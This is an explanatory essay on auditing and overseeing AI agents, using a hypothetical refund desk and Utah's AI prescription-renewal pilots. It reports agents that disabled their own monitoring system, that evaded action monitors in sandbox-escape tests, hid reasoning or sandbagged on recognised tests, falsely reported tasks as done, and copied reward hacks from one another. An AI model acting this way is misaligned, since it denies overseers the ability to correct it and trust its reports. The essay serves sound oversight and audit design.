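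People do seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. According to Anthropic's August figures, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A rejection may only express a preference, since He and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think that people judge plans well. Still, a manager who gets one question a day will probably think about it longer than one who gets 200.

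### Whether watching wears people down

A person who is attentive when monitoring starts can be much less so a month later. Bainbridge's 1983 paper drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, in which people watched for rare signals, and argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

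A related decline appeared in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also busy answering requests, whereas someone monitoring refunds may have nothing to do for hours.

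Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond tiredness, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers can lose their skill, as Bainbridge described, and newcomers may never acquire it. The harm can then spread to the agent. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model learns to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

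One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's study suggests that users do adapt their habits, but it doesn't show whether the new habits are safer.

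Another objection is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that a worn-out person won't read explanations carefully and that wrong explanations can mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist display that made people more confident in their mistakes, which supports this reply.

The last objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that training on human ratings won't achieve it if the raters prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is another reason not to count on steady improvement.

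Some of the evidence comes from personal accounts, and a refund monitor can rely on alarms instead of constant attention. Loss of skill seems the more serious problem at the refund desk. After a year without deciding any refunds, a monitor may be unable to tell whether an odd rise in refusals means the agent is misreading the policy.

Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit the desk. Staff can regularly decide some requests without the agent's help. Fifty a week would take one person 100 minutes. The retailer can also limit shift length and move people between monitoring and ordinary casework.

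Another remedy is to plant known errors and see whether people catch them. Someone who watches totals can be tested with a drill instead. Without warning, the retailer feeds a false rise in late-return refusals into the alarm system, while real payments carry on, and measures how long the person on duty takes to notice it and reach for the switch. If this takes an hour, a 5% fault would cause about 21 wrong decisions. Some drills should take place on a Sunday night. A drill also reveals whether the alarm has stopped working, which answers Bainbridge's question.

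Mitchell and colleagues warn that tests like these are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Staff may also start working just to pass the tests. The retailer could reduce both risks by changing the alarm or the shift pattern after a failed drill before it blames the person on duty.

### How far people can trust monitors now

The companies that build the most capable agents use AI to monitor them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for monitoring its internal agents. Probes measure signals inside the model, a second model reviews its behaviour, an investigative agent examines the behaviour further, and an automated investigation follows. People then decide how to respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

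Rein and Kaufman (2026) nevertheless reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers found gaps in the system as it stood in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as attempts to do something unauthorised. The institute tests new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening,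 some faster than the institute had expected.

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and part of the problem is that models now need to write less of it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

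Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request, and the institute gives no figure for how often they do this in normal use.

Monitors that read only actions have become less reliable too. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models avoided setting off such a monitor more often than older ones. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

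Tests before launch may also overstate how well a model behaves. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs. An agent may not treat real customers as it treated the test cases, so a retailer has reason to keep checking it after launch.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later training can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. UK AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself, but still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires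 a lot of reasoning.

The institute's findings are most worrying for agents with broad access to computer systems and some reason to avoid the monitor. A refund agent that misreads a deadline isn't hiding anything, and its refusals appear in the payment records whether or not it writes down its reasoning. The alarm on late returns therefore works as well with a new model as with an old one. A monitor that looks for mistakes by reading the agent's explanation of each refund would be less useful, since the explanation may leave out what led to the decision.

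Even an agent with an ordinary task can interfere with its monitor if it has the necessary access. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported incidents in which OpenAI's own agents did this. The retailer's agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change alarm thresholds, edit the payment log or restart itself after a pause. The retailer should put those controls under accounts that the agent can't use.

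## Choosing how many outputs to audit

The retailer can use an audit to estimate how many scattered mistakes the alarms miss, but it has to decide how large a sample to check. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes, because the auditor works through the letter, photographs and delivery record from scratch. At the desk's usual rate, each check costs $7.50, so 300 checks take 50 hours and cost $2,250.

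### What a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors check 300 outputs, picked at random from a batch, and find nothing wrong. The agent may be excellent, or the auditors may have been lucky. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate so high that a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest rate we can't rule out is the solution of

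(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An error-free sample of 300 therefore puts the rate below about 1%, and this limit is nearly the same for a batch of a million decisions as for one of 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without that complication can only rule out rates above about 3%.

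The rule applies only if the auditors find no errors. An agent with a 1% error rate would produce three in an average sample of 300, and each one raises the bound:

| Errors found in 300 outputs | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Comparing two versions of an agent takes far more checks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a test needs about 3,679 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A retailer that audits 300 outputs before an upgrade and 300 after it usually cannot tell whether the upgrade helped.

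### Faults too rare for a sample

The same equation gives the number of outputs auditors must check to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once:

| Share of outputs the fault affects | Outputs to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $440 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $22,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $225,000 |

Sampling is very good at finding common faults. The misread 30-day deadline affects 2% of requests, so a random sample of 300 would miss it only about one time in 400. After finding the fault, the retailer would still have to list every affected customer.

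With rare faults, however, auditing 300 of the retailer's 10,000 daily decisions lets through about 33 wrong outputs on average before one is audited, because the audit covers only 3% of decisions. This average is the same however rare the fault is, but a rarer fault takes longer to reach it. Thirty-three mistaken $20 credits cost $660, which the retailer can tolerate. Thirty-three emails that disclose a customer's medical condition to a stranger would be much more serious, which is one more reason to limit the agent to fixed messages.

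Kaur found the same limit in safety tests of AI models. Seven of eight widely used test suites were large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers if a model produced none, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, was too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Kaur argues that for harms much rarer than that, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

### Checking more of the costly cases

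A simple random sample consists mostly of cheap, ordinary cases. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 decisions concern orders above $300. A sample of 300 decisions would include about 15 of them, and even if all 15 were correct, the error rate for expensive orders could be as high as 18%.

The retailer can instead use stratified sampling, dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose it checks 100 expensive orders and 200 of the rest. If it finds no errors, it could put the error rate below 3% for expensive orders and below 1.5% for the others. The retailer learns much more about the expensive orders and a little less about the others, for the same money.

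It then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose auditors find six errors among the 100 expensive orders and one among the other 200. That is seven errors in 300 checks, or 2.3%, but the figure is far too high because the sample contains so many expensive orders. The weighted estimate is

(500 × 6% + 9,500 × 0.5%) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.8%

Software can also form the groups by flagging suspicious cases, but some methods catch far more than others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways of finding "false successes", tasks that an agent reported as done when they weren't. Each method flagged 10% of an agent's runs on a customer-service test. A small classifier trained to find false successes caught 72% of them. The best AI judge, a general language model prompted to assess the runs, caught 13%, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would catch.

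If a classifier worked that well at the refund desk, it would flag 1,000 decisions that included 72 of the day's 100 errors. Auditors who checked 150 flagged decisions and 150 of the other 9,000 would find about 11 errors, compared with about three in a simple random sample of 300. They would still need to check unflagged decisions, because those include the 28 errors the classifier misses.

### Grading everything and correcting the grader

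Another possibility is to have an AI grader judge every output and use human checks on a random sample to correct its total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to do this without assuming that the grader is accurate. For an error rate, their estimate is

share flagged in the batch − (share flagged in the sample − share people find wrong in the sample)

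The part in brackets is the grader's average mistake, which only the human checks can reveal. Suppose the agent makes 300,000 decisions in a month, the grader flags 1.3% of them as wrong, and people check 1,000 with these results:

| | Grader flagged it | Grader passed it |
|---|---|---|
| People found it wrong | 8 | 2 |
| People found it correct | 4 | 986 |

In the sample, the grader flagged 1.2% of outputs and people found 1.0% wrong, so the grader's figure is 0.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from 1.3% gives an estimate of 1.1%.

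Combining the human checks with the grader's results reduces the margin of error. The human checks alone would give an estimate of 1.0%, plus or minus 0.62 percentage points. The combined estimate has a margin of 0.48 points, because its uncertainty comes mainly from the six cases on which people and the grader disagreed. Without the grader, the retailer would need about 1,650 human checks to get the same precision.

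A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If it had wrongly flagged 20 correct decisions in the sample instead of four, the margin would be 0.91 points, and the retailer would do better to ignore the grader. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a number, λ, chosen to suit their quality. In this example the best λ is about 0.28, which lowers the margin to 0.54 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased.

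These margins rely on an approximation that works badly when a sample contains only a few errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for small tests. If people and the grader agreed on all 1,000 cases, the formula would give a margin of almost zero, but by the rule of three, the grader could still be missing errors in up to 0.3% of outputs.

### Why one agent's errors come in groups

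An agent's errors tend to come in groups because the same fault can cause many of them. If it wrongly refuses one parcel delayed by a postal strike, it has probably refused the other parcels delayed by that strike too.

This doesn't invalidate the rule of three if the retailer picks outputs by lottery from the whole batch. The bound then holds for that batch, even if every error has the same cause. The trouble starts when auditors take outputs in clumps. They might choose 30 products and read ten decisions on each, for example, because it takes time to learn how a product fails. Ten decisions about one kettle provide less information than ten about different products. The usual correction, which statisticians call the design effect, is

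effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of outputs checked, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the outputs in a group are. If ρ is 0, an error in one output doesn't help predict errors in the rest of its group, and if ρ is 1, the outputs in each group are either all correct or all wrong.

With 300 outputs in 30 groups of ten and a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample is 300 ÷ 2.8, or about 107. The rule of three then gives a bound of 2.8% instead of 1%. If ρ were 1, the effective sample would be 30 and the bound would be about 10%.

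Kaur cautions that using the effective sample this way is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between groups. For the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.8%, so the simple formula's bound is too high here. With either method, 300 clean outputs are no longer enough to show that the error rate is below 1%.

The retailer can estimate ρ from its own audits, but it needs enough groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), standard corrections for grouped data tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. Checking two decisions on each of 150 products is usually better than checking ten on each of 30. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, a test set of 17,942 rows built from only nine sentences. A model that has learned one of those sentences will probably get thousands of rows right.

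Groups also matter when the retailer wants to predict next month's error rate. Even a perfectly random sample of February's decisions is a poor guide to December, when customers return products and make up excuses that the agent hasn't seen before.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the errors of a retailer's ten agents are independent if the agents can see each other's work. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

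Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled any code that passed the tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

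Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had caught them. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record works better.

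Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Forty-four percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The experiments may exaggerate the danger for a refund desk, where an honest agent can usually complete its task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and one model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about 80% of the agents. But cheating has spread without anyone planting it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library of successful solutions, although some agents objected.

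The equivalent at the refund desk would be a file of past decisions that agents consult as precedents. One wrong refund that passed the payment checks could then lead agents to approve hundreds more. Auditors should treat all agents that share such a file as one group, and the retailer should have a person check each decision before adding it to the file.

### Passing or failing a day's work

The retailer also needs a rule for what to do once it has estimated the error rate. Manufacturers have used such a rule, called acceptance sampling, for about a century. A buyer who can't test every part in every delivery, or lot, tests n parts from each lot and accepts it if no more than c are defective. Otherwise the buyer sends the lot back or inspects every part in it.

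The refund desk could treat each day's decisions as a lot. These two plans both have a 5% chance of accepting a day with a 1% error rate, but they treat good agents very differently:

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 300 checks, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 915 checks, up to 4 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 52% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

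An agent that gets only 0.2% of its decisions wrong would fail the smaller test on nearly half of all days, and each failure would mean reading 10,000 decisions. The larger test avoids most of those false alarms but costs about $6,900 a day, almost half the price of a quick look at every decision. The retailer could run it once a week instead, but the results would come too late for most of the payments.

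A factory holds a lot in the warehouse until it passes the test. Refunds need a similar delay, such as the overnight hold on payments. Without one, the retailer can use the test only to decide whether to look for mistakes that have already reached customers.

If the clerks corrected every error in the lots that failed, the smaller plan would keep the average error rate after inspection below about 0.12%, however bad the agent was, because a bad agent's lots would fail almost every day. But the clerks miss some errors. If they caught 70%, an agent with a 1% error rate would still leave about 33 wrong decisions a day.

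### How lawyers stopped reading every document

Parties to a US lawsuit must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, and a large case can involve millions of pages. Lawyers used to read them all. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, in 2012, was the first case in which a court expressly approved using machine learning to sort the documents. The software predicts which documents are relevant, and people read those and leave most of the rest unread.

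Lawyers use an elusion test to check for relevant documents that the software missed. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that the test has become popular because other measures need very large samples when relevant documents are rare.

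A low elusion rate can be misleading, though. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that 3% elusion doesn't mean the review found 97% of the relevant documents. If the software discards 800,000 documents and 1% of them are relevant, the review has missed 8,000. That is a small share of the relevant documents if the review found 90,000, but half of them if it found only 8,000.

For this reason, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), ordered samples from every group of documents, including those that people had read. With invented totals, the court's method works like this:

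| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 100,000 | 500 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Discarded unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 |

The review found about 90,000 of 100,000 relevant documents, a recall of about 90%. A lawyer familiar with the case had to read all 3,000 sampled documents without knowing which group they came from or how anyone had classified them. The other side and a court-appointed expert, the special master, then received the results and any relevant documents the review had missed.

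The court required this kind of check even if people had read every document, and in that case the sample of rejected documents rose to 2,500.

A refund desk can use the same method by treating refusals as its discard pile and auditing them separately from payments, but the court's standard is too lenient for refunds. The court said that recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, although the importance of the missed documents also counted. A lawsuit can proceed without a quarter of the relevant documents, especially if many are near-duplicates. But a retailer that found only 75% of the customers entitled to refunds would wrongly deny money to the other 25%.

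### Checking the auditors

The rule of three assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only some of them, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (n × catch rate)

With a catch rate of 70%, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below 1.4%, not 1%.

The retailer can measure the catch rate by planting 50 decisions known to be wrong among the 300 real ones and having the auditors judge all 350. If they find 40 of the 50, their catch rate is about 80%, although with so few planted errors it could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. The planted errors should be copies of real mistakes from earlier audits, because invented ones may be too obvious. Planting also makes errors much more common than usual, so auditors may be more alert than in an ordinary sample.

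Kaur asks for something similar in safety tests, a "positive control", in which testers run the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and report how often they detect it. Developers often build such models but almost never report the result, so nobody can tell how much to trust a clean test. Kaur adds that detection alone isn't enough, because a test that flags every model would also detect every dangerous one. The retailer should therefore count how many correct decisions its auditors mark as wrong.

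A second reader can judge some of the same cases, but only without seeing the first reader's verdict or the agent's. Seeing either verdict could sway the second reader, as the AI suggestions swayed the radiologists.

Agreement between two readers doesn't prove that they are right, even when they work independently. At the refund desk, an auditor who approves everything without reading it will agree with a perfect auditor 99% of the time. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers, or 96%. But people had marked 43 of the answers wrong, so a judge that called every answer wrong would have agreed with them 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.83 for the real judge and would be zero for a judge that called every answer wrong.

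An audit also depends on whose verdict serves as the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 sets of code-quality cases, but human experts had scored only 15 of the sets. A model calibrated on the experts' scores had labelled the other 39, so the published agreement is mostly agreement between models. People can also share a mistake, for example when two clerks misread the 30-day deadline in the same way. Thresholds based on agreement, like those Utah set for AI prescription renewals, have the same weakness.

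Vaid's study combines several of these checks. A program flagged possible cheats, and language models then judged every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others, in shuffled order and without knowing which experiment group each came from. In the first experiment, the models confirmed only 78% of the flags, and Vaid revised the program. The models may all have missed problems that a human reader would have noticed.

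### Who draws the sample

The manager who runs the refund desk shouldn't choose the sample, because a clean audit makes the manager look better. Even with random samples, the manager could cheat by discarding bad results and drawing again. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing a 300-output audit with no errors, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Someone outside the desk, such as the finance department's auditor, should fix the sample size and pass mark in advance, draw the sample once and report the result whatever it is. If the retailer can't afford an independent auditor, it can follow the Illinois court and send the full results to somebody with a reason to challenge them.

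The auditor should draw the sample from the list of all requests that customers sent, not from the agent's log. If the agent loses a request or never answers it, the log may contain no decision to audit, even though the customer is still waiting.

The agent must not be able to tell which outputs the auditors will check. Kaur notes that models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognise, and an agent could likewise be more careful on cases it expects someone to read. An agent can easily discover a rule such as "every 33rd request", or spot a test customer whose account has no past orders. The simplest precaution is to choose the sample at random after the agent has finished the day's decisions and can no longer change them. The auditor should also keep the list of sampled cases where the agent can't read it, or the next day's agent could learn which kinds of request people tend to check.

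## Moving from review to monitoring in stages

On the agent's first day, the retailer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes or how well its clerks will catch and repair them. It can start by having people judge everything, and reduce the checking as evidence comes in:

| Stage | What people check | What the retailer should know before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review before release | Every decision, before the customer hears of it | The error rate is below a limit set beforehand. |
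| 2. Review after release | Every decision, within a day | The alarms work, and staff can find and reverse mistakes in time. |
| 3. Monitoring and audit | Alarms and a random sample | The agent stays here while the audits stay within the limit. |

Stage 2 tests whether the retailer's alarms go off and whether staff can cancel a bad payment in time. Stage 1 can't test this because every decision waits for a clerk, so few mistakes reach customers. If the retailer went straight to sampling, it would find out only after people had stopped reading most decisions. Stage 2 doesn't suit irreversible actions, which should keep waiting for a person.

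For stage 1, the retailer could use the acceptance test that allows four errors in 915 careful checks, and have clerks decide each case before they see the agent's answer. At full volume, the desk makes 915 decisions in just over two hours, so the retailer should spread the test over several weeks. Otherwise, the agent could pass in one morning without handling any sale items.

### Reasons to go back

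The retailer should write down in advance what will move the agent back to an earlier stage, because the retailer will be reluctant to give up the savings later.

A new model version is the clearest reason to repeat the stage 1 test, because the old results came from a system that is no longer running, and the new one may be worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. Each repeat costs about $6,900. Even with a new version every month, that is about $82,000 a year, compared with $5.5 million for reviewing every decision.

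A policy change affects fewer cases. If the retailer shortens the deadline for sale goods, only decisions about sale goods need to wait for a clerk's review again.

New kinds of case are harder to spot because nobody announces them. The retailer's software could count the audited decisions for each combination of product type and return reason, and hold decisions for review if their combination has fewer than 59. That is the number of error-free checks needed to infer an error rate below 5%.

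The retailer needs a numerical rule for when a rise in errors sends the agent back to stage 2. Suppose the agent normally gets 0.3% of its decisions wrong, the retailer audits 300 decisions a week, and the rule is four or more errors in a week. An unchanged agent would trigger this rule by chance about once in 75 weeks. If the error rate rose to 2%, each weekly audit would have an 85% chance of triggering the rule. At 1%, the chance would be 35%, so the retailer would take about three weeks on average to notice.

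Returning to review of every decision also requires staff. A clerk reads about 240 decisions a day, so if the retailer has kept only five of its 42 clerks, it can review 1,200 of its 10,000 daily decisions. It would have to hire quickly or make most customers wait. A retailer that plans to return to full review if monitoring fails should keep enough trained staff to do so, which reduces the savings from monitoring.

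### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has written a similar sequence into a contract with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. By law, only licensed professionals can prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of state rules while a company tests a product. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

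A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. The AI checks the prescription against a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change a dose or start a new drug. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and pharmacists and patients can also ask for one.

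| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press accounts differ from the agreement. Early reports described 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would have required 2,250 patients before phase 2 because the agreement lists nine classes. The agreement requires 250 patients in total across all drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

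The agreement requires the company to measure how many requests the AI approves in phase 1, how often physicians agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It doesn't set a pass mark for any of these, and it has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The state can also end the pilot at any time or amend the protocol in writing. It could therefore order a return to full review, but this wouldn't happen automatically.

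A fixed percentage is also a poor way to size the phase 3 sample. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians will read 50 to 100 of them. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6% with a sample of 50, or 3% with 100. At 100,000 renewals a month, they would have to read at least 5,000, although 50 to 100 would give about the same precision as before.

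### The first five months

The state published results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, in the other 9%, the physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed these requests and usually thought them unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal.

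The 97% figure favors the AI, because only the recommendations that a physician had questioned got a second reading. Suppose two physicians had read every recommendation and each had questioned 9%, including 3% that they both questioned, as the results imply. Each would have questioned another 6% alone, so both would have approved only 85%. They would have agreed with each other 88% of the time, about as often as a physician agreed with the AI. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's summary for the Medical Licensing Board, likewise reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

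This calculation assumes that the second physician judged independently. But the second physician was responding to a colleague's request for more information, and may have judged differently from someone starting afresh.

The agreement rate could overstate how safe the renewals are. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company wants the pilot to advance. They also judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might see no problem and approve the renewal. But a request for more information doesn't prove that the renewal was wrong, so the AI's error rate could also be well below 9%.

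The disagreements seem to have been mild. Doctronic rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and at about three months the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when the system was deliberately misused, but the office thought the safeguards greatly limited the danger to ordinary patients. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

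The AI sent the other 28% of cases to physicians, who found 31% of these escalations, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all the cases that physicians found overly cautious to escalate, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%.

Such a change should count as a new version. The additional approvals would be cases the AI previously classed as doubtful, so the 91% agreement rate doesn't apply to them. An imprecise adjustment could also release cases that needed a physician. The state's office wrote that it would like less overcaution in the long term but "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned that after an AI tool is approved, companies may make significant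 changes to it with less scrutiny than it first received, TechTarget reported.

### Testing Legion Health's pass marks

Utah set pass marks for a second company, Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before release, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 after release, and the rate must exceed 99%. After that, review drops to monthly random samples. The AI must immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or who asks for a person.

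To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first test and nine in the second. If it only just passes, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3.6% after the first test and 1.6% after the second, using one-sided 95% bounds like those for audits. The chance of passing depends on the true rate:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
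|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | under 1% |

The second test is much better at detecting a mediocre system, but it takes place after patients have received their medicines. An AI with a 2% disagreement rate would pass the first test almost half the time and, if it passed, would issue about 20 disputed renewals among the next 1,000.

These figures assume that the physicians notice every bad renewal. If 3% of renewals are bad and the physicians notice only half of them, the AI's chance of passing the first test rises from 13% to 68%. Because careless review makes the test easier to pass, the state should also test the physicians with planted errors, as the retailer can test its auditors.

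Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first test, whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Legion covers a narrower set of drugs, on which physicians may agree more often. But if physicians agree with each other on only about 88% of renewals, an AI can't reach 98% unless its cases are easier, the reviewers object only to clear mistakes, or they defer to the AI. A high threshold could therefore encourage reviewers to defer.

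Utah's newer guidance deals with part of this problem. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to report publicly every quarter how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. The reports should also give the current phase, the dates of any phase changes, and the results that justified each change.

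### How thinly 250 patients cover 192 drugs

Doctronic's original list contains 192 drugs, from vitamins to blood thinners, which is about 1.3 patients per drug in phase 1. If each patient renewed one drug and all the drugs were equally popular, about 52 drugs would have no cases in phase 1. Real demand is less even, which could raise that number, but patients who renew several drugs would lower it.

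The overall agreement rate could therefore come mostly from common, low-risk drugs. Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. If demand were even, they would account for about four of the first 250 patients. If physicians agreed with the AI on all four, the true disagreement rate for those drugs could still be as high as 53%. After 1,250 patients there would be about 20 such cases, and if physicians agreed with the AI on all of them, the rate could still be as high as about 14%.

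The state could instead move each group of drugs forward separately. Antihistamines might reach sampling after a few hundred clean reviews, while blood thinners stayed in phase 1 until they had the same number. The pilot would take longer, and rarely used drugs might never qualify, but physicians would have few renewals of those drugs to review.

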